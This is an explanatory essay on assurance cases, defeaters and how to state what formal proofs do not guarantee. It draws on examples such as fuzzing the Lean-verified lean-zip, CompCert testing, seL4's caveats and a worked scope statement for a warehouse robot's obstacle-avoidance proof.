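A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from one to the other. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) illustrates three kinds with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird". A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as that Tweety is a penguin. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as that Tweety is actually a bat. An *undercutting* defeater leaves the evidence unchallenged but gives a reason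 why the conclusion may not follow, such as that Tweety's species can fly but Tweety is still too young.

*Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) does the same for a claim backed by a proof. The claim is that nobody can start a certain engine without authenticating. The evidence is a proof that, in a state-machine model of the authentication protocol, an unauthenticated user can never reach the state "start engine". The first three columns below follow the paper's argument, and the last column adds ways to answer the doubts about the proof and the theorem.

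| Kind | Target | Doubt | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The protocol has a defect that lets an unauthenticated user start the engine | The proof, if it survives the doubts below |
| Undermining | The proof | The proof has a bug | A clean rebuild and a second proof checker |
| Undercutting | The step from model to engine | The theorem doesn't correctly express authentication | A translation by someone who hasn't read the requirement |
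| Undercutting | The step from model to engine | The model isn't credible | A tool derived the model from the actual code, every state is reachable, and the theorem failed in earlier versions of the model |

The earlier failures are reassuring because they show that the model can expose a bad protocol. But none of the evidence in the bottom row is about how the physical engine behaves. The argument also contains no recorded doubt about the step from "the protocol has no defect" to "no unauthenticated user can start the engine". That step can fail because a thief could bypass the protocol by running a wire from the battery to the starter motor.

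Some doubts are a matter of degree. Goodenough and Weinstock's other example is a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them, so by Pythagoras the third side is 5. Suppose we measure the two sides to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree, all with 99 per cent confidence. We then know the third side only to within about 0.05, but the claim requires it to within 0.02. An error of one degree alone changes the length by 0.04, so supporting the claim requires measuring the angle more accurately, and rechecking the proof would not help.

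Engineers now call this method *eliminative argumentation*. A claim is justified only to the extent that people have found reasons to doubt it and removed them, and a successful test adds no support until someone states which doubt it removes. Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified. In their example, they list six specific doubts about the claim that a medical device's keypad markings are unambiguous. The evidence removes four, so confidence in the claim is 4|6, read "four out of six".

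This figure is not a probability, because if somebody thought of four more doubts and removed them all, it would become 8|10 even though the keypad was the same. Goodenough and colleagues say that the second number is not very interesting and that readers should look at the doubts that remain. Here, the remaining doubts are whether the people who tried the keypad were typical and whether they used it in typical conditions.

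### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Eliminative argumentation tries to refute the claim that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) keeps the usual positive argument for safety but requires a systematic search for defeaters. It also requires the lower claims in the argument to logically imply the claim above them wherever possible, so that any gap is visible.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats each claim in an assurance case as true, false or unsupported. Recording a doubt about a claim makes that claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. If an investigation refutes the doubt, the claims regain their previous status, and the record stays as a comment for later reviewers. If it confirms the doubt, the engineers have to change the argument and perhaps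 the system, or explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. The case stays open until they have settled every doubt in one of these ways.

In one example, engineers argue that a newly installed electric light is all right because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all right. A reviewer doubts that this is enough, since all three parts may work today and fail next week. The doubt leaves the top claim unsupported, and the engineers notice that they never said how long the light has to last. They rewrite the claim to cover a stated period and add evidence that the bulb is an LED.

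A confirmed defeater normally makes a claim unsupported rather than false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, a bug in the proof that thieves cannot start the engine would not show that they can.

Under eliminative argumentation, a case with one doubt left out of a hundred scores 99|100, while under Assurance 2.0 it is simply open, as it would be with fifty doubts left. The stricter rule seems better for a proof, since a single wrong definition can make the whole theorem irrelevant. Assurance 2.0 does allow numbers for comparing finished cases. By default, the doubt in each supporting claim is added up, so three claims with 1 per cent doubt each give 3 per cent doubt in the claim they support. Adding is cautious, because the chance that at least one of the three is wrong can't exceed the sum, whether or not they fail independently.

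### A checklist and a form

Someone still has to think of the possible doubts about a safety argument, which are called defeaters. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) set out to give reviewers a checklist of them. They searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. Many papers contained part of a safety case but mentioned no defeaters, and the team ended up with six arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Two of the researchers labelled the defeaters independently, and the team agreed on seven categories.

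| Category | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Two one-minute flights went well, so the battery will last for eight minutes |
| Context | The pilot misjudges how long the mission will take |
| Evidence | The tests that set the wind limit included no turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the radio |
| Structure | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
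| Adversary | Someone jams the radio |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence defeats the obstacle avoidance |

Six arguments are a small sample, and nearly all the published examples are about one kind of aircraft. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and they warn that reviewers with a list may stop thinking of doubts that aren't on it. They tried the taxonomy on one further case, their own, and left user studies to later work. None of the examples covers empty theorems or skipped modules, so anyone checking a formal proof would need to add entries for these.

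In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) present a form for recording doubts, or defeaters. They drew its 16 items from 46 papers and their own experience. The form records the version, date and status, then what the doubt affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has dealt with it. Several published defeaters, according to the paper, amount to "Unless it doesn't work," and the items are meant to force people to be more specific.

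One of the two case studies concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. Its safety case includes the claim that the detect-and-avoid system reliably identifies nearby hazards, on the assumption that several sensors make up for one another's errors. According to the card that records a doubt about this, badly calibrated sensors can make the combined reading worse, so that the drone alternates between "avoid" and "ignore". The drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The doubt is still open, and according to the card, the remedy isn't available on every airframe.

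Filling in a form doesn't ensure that the reasoning on it is consistent. The card lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a two-second limit. It also lists radar clutter as a cause, but the remedy, which stops the camera from pointing near the sun, does nothing about clutter. A reviewer can still notice both problems in a few minutes because the description, measurements and remedy are on one page.

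The other card is about a DNA circuit that detects the order in which molecules arrive. Its status is "mitigated", but someone who read only the status would miss the listed residual risks of temperature, ageing chemicals and timing errors that could build up when circuits are joined.

Gohar and colleagues published twelve more cards from seven systems. The form's designers filled in these cards themselves, so the cards show that the form can be used, but not whether it helps anyone else. The team also warns of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many harmless doubts, resolves them all and leaves out the serious ones.

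### Fuzzing lean-zip

Running the program can reveal problems that nobody thought of while reading the proof. The best place to aim tests is the boundary between verified and unverified code. Code just outside the boundary often receives hostile input first, and the verified code relies on the runtime beneath it for everything it does. Testing against an outside reference can also show that the specification is wrong, as the RISC-V certification tests did for SP1's JALR instruction.

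lean-zip is a program for compressing and decompressing files that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. By itself, this would also hold for a program that copied the data both times, but the proofs cover other parts of the compression method as well.

In April 2026 a blogger tested lean-zip by *fuzzing*, running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. As *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes, he removed the theorems and documentation from the code and gave it to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude. He thought the agent might give up early if it knew about the correctness proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six of the program's entry points, with tools that detect memory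 errors, and also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks.

After 105,823,818 executions, fuzzing had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Four inputs caused crashes, which a blogger traced to two bugs in code the proofs did not cover.

One was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime asks for 24 + *n* bytes of memory, using 64-bit arithmetic that returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

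24 + n = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime therefore reserves about 23 bytes and writes past the end of them when it copies the file. A 156-byte ZIP file that declares this size can cause the overflow. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it affected any Lean 4 program that let an outsider choose the size.

The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorem. The code uses the size declared in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes makes the program request that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the declared size with the real one.

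The absence of memory errors may not be due to the proofs. Lean is a memory-safe language, which rules out most such errors even in programs without theorems, and Claude credited Lean's type system. The unverified archive reader had no memory error of its own either. To measure what the proofs added, somebody would have to fuzz an unverified compression program written in Lean. The tools looked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a wrong output that caused neither.

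### CompCert and three distributed systems

The experiment resembles two older ones. CompCert is a C compiler whose main stages Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Each program has only one correct result, so if two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong. In three years Csmith found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler produced wrong code for some valid program, but CompCert's errors were in its unverified front end. After its developers fixed them, about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert found no more wrong code.

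People have since found weaknesses that Csmith missed. Böhme reports that Kang and colleagues found a false axiom in CompCert's proof, which could make a compiled program compute an unexpected result. D'Silva and colleagues showed that an optimisation can preserve a program's results, as proved, and still make the program less secure. For example, if a program overwrites a password in memory after using it and never reads that memory again, a compiler may delete the overwriting step, which leaves the password in memory. Csmith can't detect this because it compares only results.

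*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, systems that keep shared data consistent across several computers and whose protocols had been proved correct. The team found the bugs through code review and testing, and some of them crashed servers or returned wrong results. The team also looked specifically for protocol errors and found none. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code, such as the layer that connects a protocol to the network and the disk. Others were in specifications and verification tools. The team then built a toolkit for testing these places, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

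In a later study, which Böhme also describes, Bognar and colleagues examined assumptions instead of code. They studied two designs for protecting programs on small devices, both of which had security proofs. They identified nine assumptions, such as that every component uses the same key size, and exploited each one in a successful attack.

### What these results support

In all three testing studies, the failures were at the boundary of the proved parts and not inside them. This is good evidence that proofs remove the kinds of bugs they cover, and a good reason to spend testing time at the boundary. The pattern doesn't always hold, though, because libcrux had false statements inside modules that its documentation listed as verified, although nobody had run the proofs for those modules.

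The results are much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do. If the trials were independent, 106 million without a failure would support a failure rate below about one in 35 million, but they aren't independent, because fuzzers build new inputs from old ones. More importantly, attackers don't choose inputs at random. Only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible sizes make the sum in Lean's runtime wrap around. Random testing could run for centuries without hitting one, but someone who had read the function could write one down immediately. Good fuzzers try extreme values for this reason, but only the ones their designers thought of.

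### Böhme's loop

Böhme proposes making the search part of verification. He calls the method counterexample-guided meta verification, and it runs as follows:

1. Prove that the system S has the properties P under the assumptions A, using a framework F, which is the logic and its tools.
2. Attack the real system.
3. If an attack succeeds, change A, P or F until the formal model of the *unrepaired* system also shows a violation.
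4. Repair the system, prove it again and return to step 2.

The verifiers carry out the third step before the repair to confirm that their new model detects the attack. If they repaired the program first, the proof might pass again without covering the problem.

In lean-zip, the overflow contradicts the assumption that the runtime reserves as much memory as the program requests. The verifiers would have to state this assumption explicitly and look for other code that depends on it, such as the function that supplies random bytes, which contains the same pattern. For the crash in the archive reader, they would have to add the property that the program never requests more memory than the file could need.

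Böhme overstates his method when he claims that it resolves the split Herley and van Oorschot describe between deductive proofs and inductive claims about real systems. The loop ends when nobody finds another attack, which depends on the attackers as well as the system, and a weak attacker would end it after one round. Böhme acknowledges that a system may appear secure only until somebody has an incentive to break it, and he agrees that formal claims are not guaranteed to hold for the deployed system.

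The method does answer the broader objection that we can learn nothing reliable about real systems from formal guarantees. After several rounds, the remaining assumptions have each survived attempts by capable people to break them. We come to trust other empirical claims in the same way. But nobody can say how much closer a given round has brought the model to the machine, and a round can take a long time. The seL4 team is still working on the one that began with Spectre in 2018.

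Böhme also suggests that the search for counterexamples could replace the social process that De Millo and colleagues found missing from program verification. It can replace part of that process, because a successful attack shows even people who have never read a theorem that it falls short. But somebody must first recognise the outcome as harm. In 2018 Google gave Android a tool for cropping images, and in 2023 researchers found that the cropped-out part was still in the file. No fuzzer would have reported a crash, so a person had to point out that someone who crops a card number out of a picture expects it to be gone.

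### Looking for confirmation

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to find some. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed all 14 people on board, gives an example. The people who prepared the safety case already assumed that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for thirty years, and they missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

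Someone who has spent years on a proof has the same temptation. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a measure of evidence that makes the bias easier to see. Write E for the evidence and C for the claim. The measure is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ].

The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a sound protocol always passes the tests below. If a friendly reviewer finds no defect in the engine's protocol, but would also have found none in a defective protocol eight times out of ten, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the review is very weak evidence. If a hired thief fails to start the engine, but would have failed only one time in ten against a defective protocol, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but estimating them helps identify evidence that would have looked the same whether the protocol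 was sound or defective.

One reply to Leveson is to build the argument on analyses designed to find hazards. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) does this with standard methods, such as working backwards from an accident to its possible causes. The evidence then comes from people who were looking for problems, though whoever writes the safety case still chooses how to use it.

The software company BlackBerry QNX reverses the bias by asking its engineers to argue that the system is *unsafe*. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports that this exposed weaknesses in the company's arguments, but the paper is the company's own account.

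Another reply is to use outside reviewers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a safety case written by the AI company Google DeepMind. Two reviewers took separate branches of the argument, looked for defeaters in every element, and then criticised each other's work. The review found undefined terms, an incomplete top claim and unresolved doubts. This seems the strongest reply, because outsiders have less reason to want the argument to succeed. Hiding the proof from the tester, as the blogger did with lean-zip, takes very little effort and can be combined with any of the other replies.

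### When to stop and what to write down

People can always raise another doubt, so Goodenough and colleagues stop when a statement is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a firmer stopping point, marked "Is OK", for steps whose premise and conclusion are logically equivalent, so the premise can't be true while the conclusion is false. The proof checker has already dealt with such steps inside a checked proof, so nearly all the judgement is needed where the argument moves from the model to the machine.

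For those parts, the team should decide in advance how much effort to put into the search, just as it sets the threshold in a falsification condition. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends working on the most significant doubts first. If the team then runs out of time or effort, the doubts it hasn't examined will be the least significant ones. The team can test the search itself by planting a few known bugs. If the searchers find only two out of ten, finding no other bugs is weak evidence that there are none. Finding all ten is more encouraging, but real bugs may be harder to find than planted ones.

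The search will leave some doubts unresolved, and each needs its own record. If a thief can start the engine with a wire, that doubt is confirmed, and the author should narrow the claim to "nobody can start the engine *through the authentication protocol* without authenticating". A doubt that nobody has settled might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The real controller may change state in a way that the model leaves out, for example when starting the engine makes the battery voltage drop |
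| Target | The step from the model to the engine |
| Raised by | An outside electrical engineer, 12 May |
| Work so far | 400 starts with a weak battery; no unauthenticated start |
| Still untested | Temperatures below −10 °C |
| Status | Open; the project lead accepts the risk for cars in mild climates, because a thief would also need access to the battery |
| Look again when | The supplier changes the controller, or the company sells the car in a colder country |

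The status entry gives a reason, so a later reader can disagree with it. The team should also record the doubts it refuted. Otherwise, the next reviewer may repeat the work, and nobody can check whether the team was right to dismiss them. To make defeater hacking harder, the project should let outsiders add entries that the developers can answer but can't delete.

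## Stating what the proof does not guarantee

Records of assumptions and open doubts usually stay inside a project, where the people who will rely on the proof never see them. A *scope statement* is the published text that tells those people what the proof covers, under which assumptions, and what it leaves out. A complete one has eight parts:

1. The theorem in plain words, with the version and configuration of the product.
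2. The assumptions, and who keeps each one true.
3. Properties that nobody proved.
4. Components that the proof does not cover.
5. Conditions outside the model.
6. How strongly the evidence supports each part.
7. The falsification conditions.
8. The changes after which the statement lapses.

Properties and components need separate entries because a project may prove different things about different parts of its code. The developers of mlkem-native, another implementation of the ML-KEM standard, proved that its assembly code computes the right results. For the C code, they proved memory safety, type safety and the absence of undefined behaviour (operations that the language gives no meaning to). C code with all three properties could still compute the wrong key, which few people would guess from the words "formally verified".

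Strictly speaking, "there is no fire in the lift shaft" is an assumption, but it belongs under conditions outside the model because the user has to respond to it differently. If the door sensor may be inaccurate, somebody can test and maintain it. But if there is a fire, people should take the stairs, because nobody has worked out how the lift behaves in one.

Replacing the lift's motor may make the published claim about the lift false, even though the theorem still holds, so the author should list the changes that would invalidate the claim.

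### Three published examples

Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a set of slides for people who use the seL4 kernel, starts from conclusions that they might wrongly draw:

| Mistaken conclusion | Correction |
|---|---|
| I have downloaded seL4, so I have a verified kernel | Only some configurations have proofs |
| My system runs on a verified configuration, so it isolates its parts | That also depends on how somebody designed and initialised the system |
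| It is verified, so it has no bugs | The proofs have assumptions and a limited scope |
| Its makers call it verified, so there is a machine-checked proof of strong properties down to the binary | Other projects use the word for weaker results |

This is the best of the three examples for newcomers, because it deals with beliefs they are likely to have. Andronick also explains that, besides the kernel, somebody has to write an access policy that gives the desired protection, configure the system to follow it, and make sure that the trusted programs are correct. The kernel's proof covers only the enforcement of the policy. The slides leave the assumptions to seL4's FAQ. On the summary slide, Andronick writes that seL4 has security proofs "down to binary!", which is true only of some configurations.

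The caveats file that comes with seL4 is more useful to an engineer who has already chosen a board. The developers name the boards with proofs and list which properties they have proved for each type of processor. They warn that changing a configuration setting will generally break the proofs, and advise anyone in doubt to edit the settings and run the proofs again. They write that builds using several processor cores may contain ordinary C defects. They also say that the existing defences against timing attacks on x86 processors may be enough for a fixed device that runs known code, but probably not for a machine whose programs change.

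seL4's developers made the wording of their file more cautious even as they proved more. In an older version, only one platform had the full set of proofs, and the developers described one property as isolation between properly configured components. The later version covers more platforms and describes the same property as isolation "modulo timing channels". However, the file doesn't mention the assumption about devices that write directly to memory. It is also undated, so a reader who sees that more proofs are "expected in 2025" has to search the repository's history to find out whether that is out of date.

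Jolt is a zkVM, like SP1. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* covers some of the arithmetic routines inside it and gives four words fixed meanings:

- **Proven:** the theorem prover HOL Light derived the claim from the exact instructions in the model.
- **Checked:** a tool compared two files and would have rejected a mismatch.
- **Tested:** a program tried selected examples.
- **Trusted:** the claim assumes that this component works.

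These words prevent the common exaggeration that a proof about one layer also covers the layers around it. a16z crypto also gives the sentence people may use to describe the proof and the shorter versions they may not use, such as "Fp128 is fully verified" (Fp128 is one of the number systems the routines work in).

The guide states where the theorems don't apply. The Akita software uses Jolt's number type, but in its current settings it runs ordinary Rust code instead of the proved instructions. In an earlier build, the compiler produced many routines with the same pattern as the proved ones but with different registers. The theorem did not cover them because it names exact registers.

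The guide is weaker on consequences because it doesn't explain what could happen to a user if a multiplication went wrong. The recommended sentence about "canonical input" and a "pinned processor model" would also mean little to most readers. None of the three examples specifies an observation that would require the developers to withdraw a claim. The Jolt example comes closest, because a16z crypto lists errors that the theorem excludes, such as a missing carry between two parts of a number. To turn these into falsification conditions, a16z crypto would need to say who looks for them and which sentence it would withdraw if they found one.

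### Two overclaims, rewritten

Andronick warns that inappropriate claims will damage seL4's reputation and could have serious consequences in real systems. One such claim, which appears on many web pages, is "seL4 is bug-free". Heiser (2026) prefers "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)". That is accurate, but readers still have to find the assumptions. A more informative version would be:

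> seL4's C code does what its specification requires when it runs on one processor core of the 64-bit RISC-V board listed as verified, provided that the hardware, boot code and assembly code work and no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof does not cover mistakes in the specification or secrets that leak through timing.

The mention of the specification matters because, as the seL4 Foundation acknowledges, users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't capture.

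The other overclaim is Succinct's statement of February 2026 that it had mathematically verified all 62 core instructions of SP1. The audit supports this instead:

For 51 of SP1's 62 core instructions, Lean proofs published in October 2025 show that any row that satisfies the constraints records the result the RISC-V standard requires. They do not show this for the other 11, which are LUI, AUIPC, SLTI, JALR and all seven loads. The proofs assume that SP1's memory protection is off and that the links between rows and the underlying proving system are sound. They do not show that SP1 can certify every valid program. The proof repository does not record which version of SP1 the constraints came from.

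The last sentence is embarrassing to publish, and writing it would probably have led somebody to look up the version.

### A robot that has to stop in time

Suppose a firm sells a robot that carries boxes through warehouses and wants to advertise that it "cannot hit anything". *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives a proof the firm could use. In the paper's simplest model, every obstacle stands still and the robot drives forward, straight or along a curve. At each decision, the controller can brake, stay stopped, or accelerate, but it may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is far enough away.

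Write *v* for the robot's speed, *A* for its acceleration, *b* for the rate at which it slows when braking, and *T* for the longest time before the next decision takes effect. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for the whole of *T*. It then covers

vT + AT²/2

and reaches the speed *v* + *AT*. A robot that brakes from speed *u* travels *u*²/(2*b*) before it stops, so the braking distance is

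(v + AT)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b)(AT²/2 + Tv).

Adding the two distances gives the condition for accelerating. The nearest obstacle must be more than

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

away.

This deals with one decision, while the theorem is about a whole journey. To extend it, the proof shows that the distance to the nearest obstacle is always greater than the robot's current braking distance, *v*²/(2*b*). That is true at the start if the robot is at rest and not touching anything. The condition for accelerating keeps it true after the robot speeds up. Braking also keeps it true, because each centimetre the robot travels towards the obstacle shortens its remaining braking distance by a centimetre. On a curve, the robot can't get further from where it was than the length of its path, so driving straight is the worst case.

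Here are the distances for *v* = 2 m/s, *A* = 1 m/s² and *T* = 0.1 s, rounded up at the end because rounding down would be unsafe:

| | Dry floor, b = 4 m/s² | Wet floor, b = 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 0.205 m | 0.205 m |
| Speed when braking begins | 2.1 m/s | 2.1 m/s |
| Braking distance | 0.551 m | 1.103 m |
| Total | 0.76 m | 1.31 m |

The same theorem covers both floors because *b* can stand for any positive number, and the firm chooses that number. If the firm sets *b* to 4 and the floor is wet, a robot that accelerates when it is 0.76 m from a wall can hit it at about 1.5 m/s.

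The firm should read the theorem in the files for KeYmaera, the theorem prover, because the printed paper has two errors. The printed starting condition requires the robot to be at rest but does not require it to be clear of the obstacle, and a robot that starts in contact already violates the safety condition. The table of example distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones. In its top row, where the robot and the obstacle both move at 1 m/s, the distance is 0.61 m, but the formula gives about 1.70 m. KeYmaera checks the formula but not the examples, so the firm has to recalculate every number it publishes.

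A theorem is empty if its conditions can never all hold, so one real case where they do shows that it is not empty. For example, a robot at rest one metre from a wall needs only about 6 millimetres of clearance to begin accelerating, so it may start.

If a reviewer mutates the model by deleting the option to accelerate, the robot never moves and the proof still succeeds, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot can do anything useful. Mitsch and colleagues point this out and prove separate theorems about progress. One shows that on a straight lane without obstacles, the robot can reach a target zone and stop inside it. For an approach at 0.5 m/s, with *T* = 0.1 s and *b* = 4 m/s², the zone has to be a little over 8 centimetres long. Another shows that the robot can cross an intersection if the other vehicle never stops in the way. Neither theorem shows that the robot will get down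 an aisle with boxes in it, so arrival is one of the unproved properties.

### Narrowing the claim

Warehouses have wet patches and people, so the theorem does not support the claim "cannot hit anything". If a proof can't cover one of the ways a system may fail, its author can restrict the property, components, operating conditions or period it covers, or rely on another safeguard, but each option has a drawback for the user.

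Restricting the property is unavoidable once people are present, because somebody may walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove *passive safety*, which means that the robot is standing still if contact occurs. A person may keep approaching at speed *V* until the robot stops, which adds

V(T + (v + AT)/b)

to the distance. For someone walking at 1.5 m/s on a dry floor, this adds 0.94 m, for a total of 1.70 m. The user gives up that space, and the robot may still stop where a person with a heavy trolley can't avoid it. A stronger property also leaves other people room to stop. If they need one second to react and then slow down at 2 m/s², the distance rises to 3.76 m.

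Such distances can make a robot useless in tight spaces. In one of the paper's examples, a robot accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds. With 0.25 m of clearance in a doorway and obstacles that move at 2 m/s, it isn't allowed to move.

Authors can also leave components out of a proof. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) presents a verified monitor that keeps a robot safe even if the robot's other software is unverified, "so long as plant assumptions hold and collisionfree plans are provided". (The "plant" is the physical machine and its surroundings.) The claim is well written because the exclusions are in the same sentence as the guarantee. But the buyer must get collision-free plans from somewhere, probably a planner that nobody has verified. The evaluation used simulations, and the paper leaves real robots to future work.

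The firm could restrict the operating conditions for the wet floor in three ways. It could keep the robot off wet floors, but the robot would then stand idle whenever someone mops. It could limit the robot to 1.45 m/s on wet floors, where it would stop within 0.76 m but take 38 per cent longer to cover the same distance. Or it could require 1.31 m of clearance everywhere, which would take up warehouse space even when the floor is dry. Software developers make similar choices. AWS has verified only some of the algorithms in its cryptographic library, only on certain platforms, and in some cases only for certain input lengths, so a customer who needs another length has to rely on tests.

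Limiting how long a claim lasts helps when parts wear out. Suppose new brakes slow the robot at 5 m/s² and lose at most 0.1 m/s² a month. They should stay above 4 m/s² for ten months, so the firm could make its claim for six months at a time. The user then pays for two inspections a year and has no claim to rely on if an inspection is late.

Covering the gap with another safeguard, such as a fence or a monitor, adds the assumption that the safeguard works. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that switches to backup measurements and a precomputed escape route when a monitor detects that the robot's perception has failed. The guarantee holds only if the monitor never misses such a failure. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* explains that the system can discard a bad command before it reaches the motors,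 but a physical departure from the model has already happened by the time the monitor detects it. The user also has to pay for the extra equipment and put up with its false alarms.

### The robot's scope statement

Suppose the firm decides to sell the robot for dry, level aisles that are closed to people. Its assumption table, with the support graded in Jolt's terms, might be:

| Assumption | If it is false | Support | Who keeps it true |
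|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the robot at 4 m/s² or more | It needs more than 0.76 m to stop | Tested | Site manager |
| The robot responds within 0.1 s | With a delay of 0.3 s it needs 1.31 m | Tested | The firm |
| It never accelerates faster than 1 m/s² | It is going too fast when it begins to brake, for example on a ramp | Tested on level floors | The firm |
| The sensor detects every obstacle within 0.76 m and never overstates the distance | The robot may drive into a glass door | Trusted | Site manager marks glass and thin posts |
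| Obstacles stand still | The robot may hit a person | Known to be false when people are present | Site manager closes the aisle |
| The installer measures distance from the nearest point of the robot's body | The robot's corners hit things | Checked against the settings file | Installer |
| The robot starts at rest, clear of obstacles | It may already be too close to stop | Trusted | Operator |

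The sixth row is necessary because Mitsch and colleagues treat the robot as a single point.

The exclusions have to include sensor errors, although the paper covers some of them. If the robot's estimate of its own position can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres, it needs 5 centimetres more clearance. If its speed reading can be wrong, it has to assume the highest speed consistent with the reading. But Mitsch and colleagues prove these two cases separately, and they leave errors in the measured distance to an obstacle for future work. The firm can add a safety margin for several errors at once, but it can't cite any one of these theorems as proof that the margin is enough.

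The firm also has to choose observations that would count against its claim. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² from 2 m/s stops in 0.50 m. If the tester can measure to within a centimetre, a single stop longer than 0.51 m shows that the brakes are weaker than the firm assumed. The measurement should begin when the brakes engage, because any earlier delay is part of *T*.

To test the delay, a tester can drop a screen in front of the moving robot and use an external timer to measure how long the wheels take to start slowing. The controller's own log is not enough, since it can't record the time the sensor takes to deliver a reading. The delay looks short if the screen falls just before the sensor takes a reading, so the tester should drop the screen many times at random moments.

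Before paying for these tests, the firm could run a monitor in simulation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses ModelPlex this way on a safety model of self-driving cars, to flag where the simulation does not match the formal model and to help choose the parameters. Simulation does not replace the brake test, because the simulated floor may be more reliable for braking than the warehouse floor.

In the firm's brochure, the claim could then be:

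> In a dry, level aisle closed to people, the R2 robot stops before it touches any stationary obstacle that its sensor detects from at least 0.76 m away. This guarantee does not apply on wet floors or near people.

The full statement would be one click away:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Theorem | In the model, a robot that starts at rest and clear of obstacles never touches a stationary obstacle |
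| Product | R2 with controller 4.1, which accelerates only from speeds of 2 m/s or less; A = 1 m/s², b = 4 m/s², T = 0.1 s |
| Assumptions | The seven in the table above |
| Not proved | That the robot reaches its destination or keeps its load on board |
| Components not covered | Route planner, sensor and its software, motor, brakes, and the compiled controller |
| Outside the model | People and other moving obstacles; sensor errors; wet floors; ramps; reversing; loads over 50 kg |
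| Support | KeYmaera checked the theorem. Engineers tested the installed controller, but nobody proved that its code follows the model. The table above grades the assumptions |
| Braking condition | If an inspector hired by the customer measures one stop longer than 0.51 m from 2 m/s, in monthly tests with a full load on a dry floor, the firm withdraws the figure of 0.76 m |
| Delay condition | If the same inspector measures one delay longer than 0.1 s in 300 screen drops, after installation or any software update, the firm withdraws "stops before it touches" until it has corrected the distance |
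| Lapses | On 31 March 2027, or earlier if anybody changes the controller, wheels, brakes, sensor or floor surface |

Neither condition would refute the theorem. If the robot took 0.80 m to stop from 2 m/s, its brakes would slow it at 2.5 m/s², and the same formula would give a new distance of 1.09 m.

### The objection that disclaimers go unread or excuse poor work

Murray and van Oorschot's comparison with the fine print in an insurance policy also applies to this table. A warehouse manager may never read the table, and a firm could publish it mainly to protect itself after an accident.

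One answer is to give readers a short version first. The README of mlkem-native has a note that formal verification "is never absolute", and links to a detailed analysis of scope, assumptions and risks. The analysis is valuable, but the note is true of every proof, so a buyer learns nothing from it about this one. The claim itself should include the exclusions most likely to hurt somebody, as the robot's brochure does with the wet floor and the people.

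Having the product enforce a limit is even better, because then nobody has to read about it. Jolt's proof runner won't link its proof to a build for any platform that isn't on its list, so nobody can accidentally apply the claim to a similar platform. The robot's controller could likewise cap the speed at 1.45 m/s after any stop that took too long.

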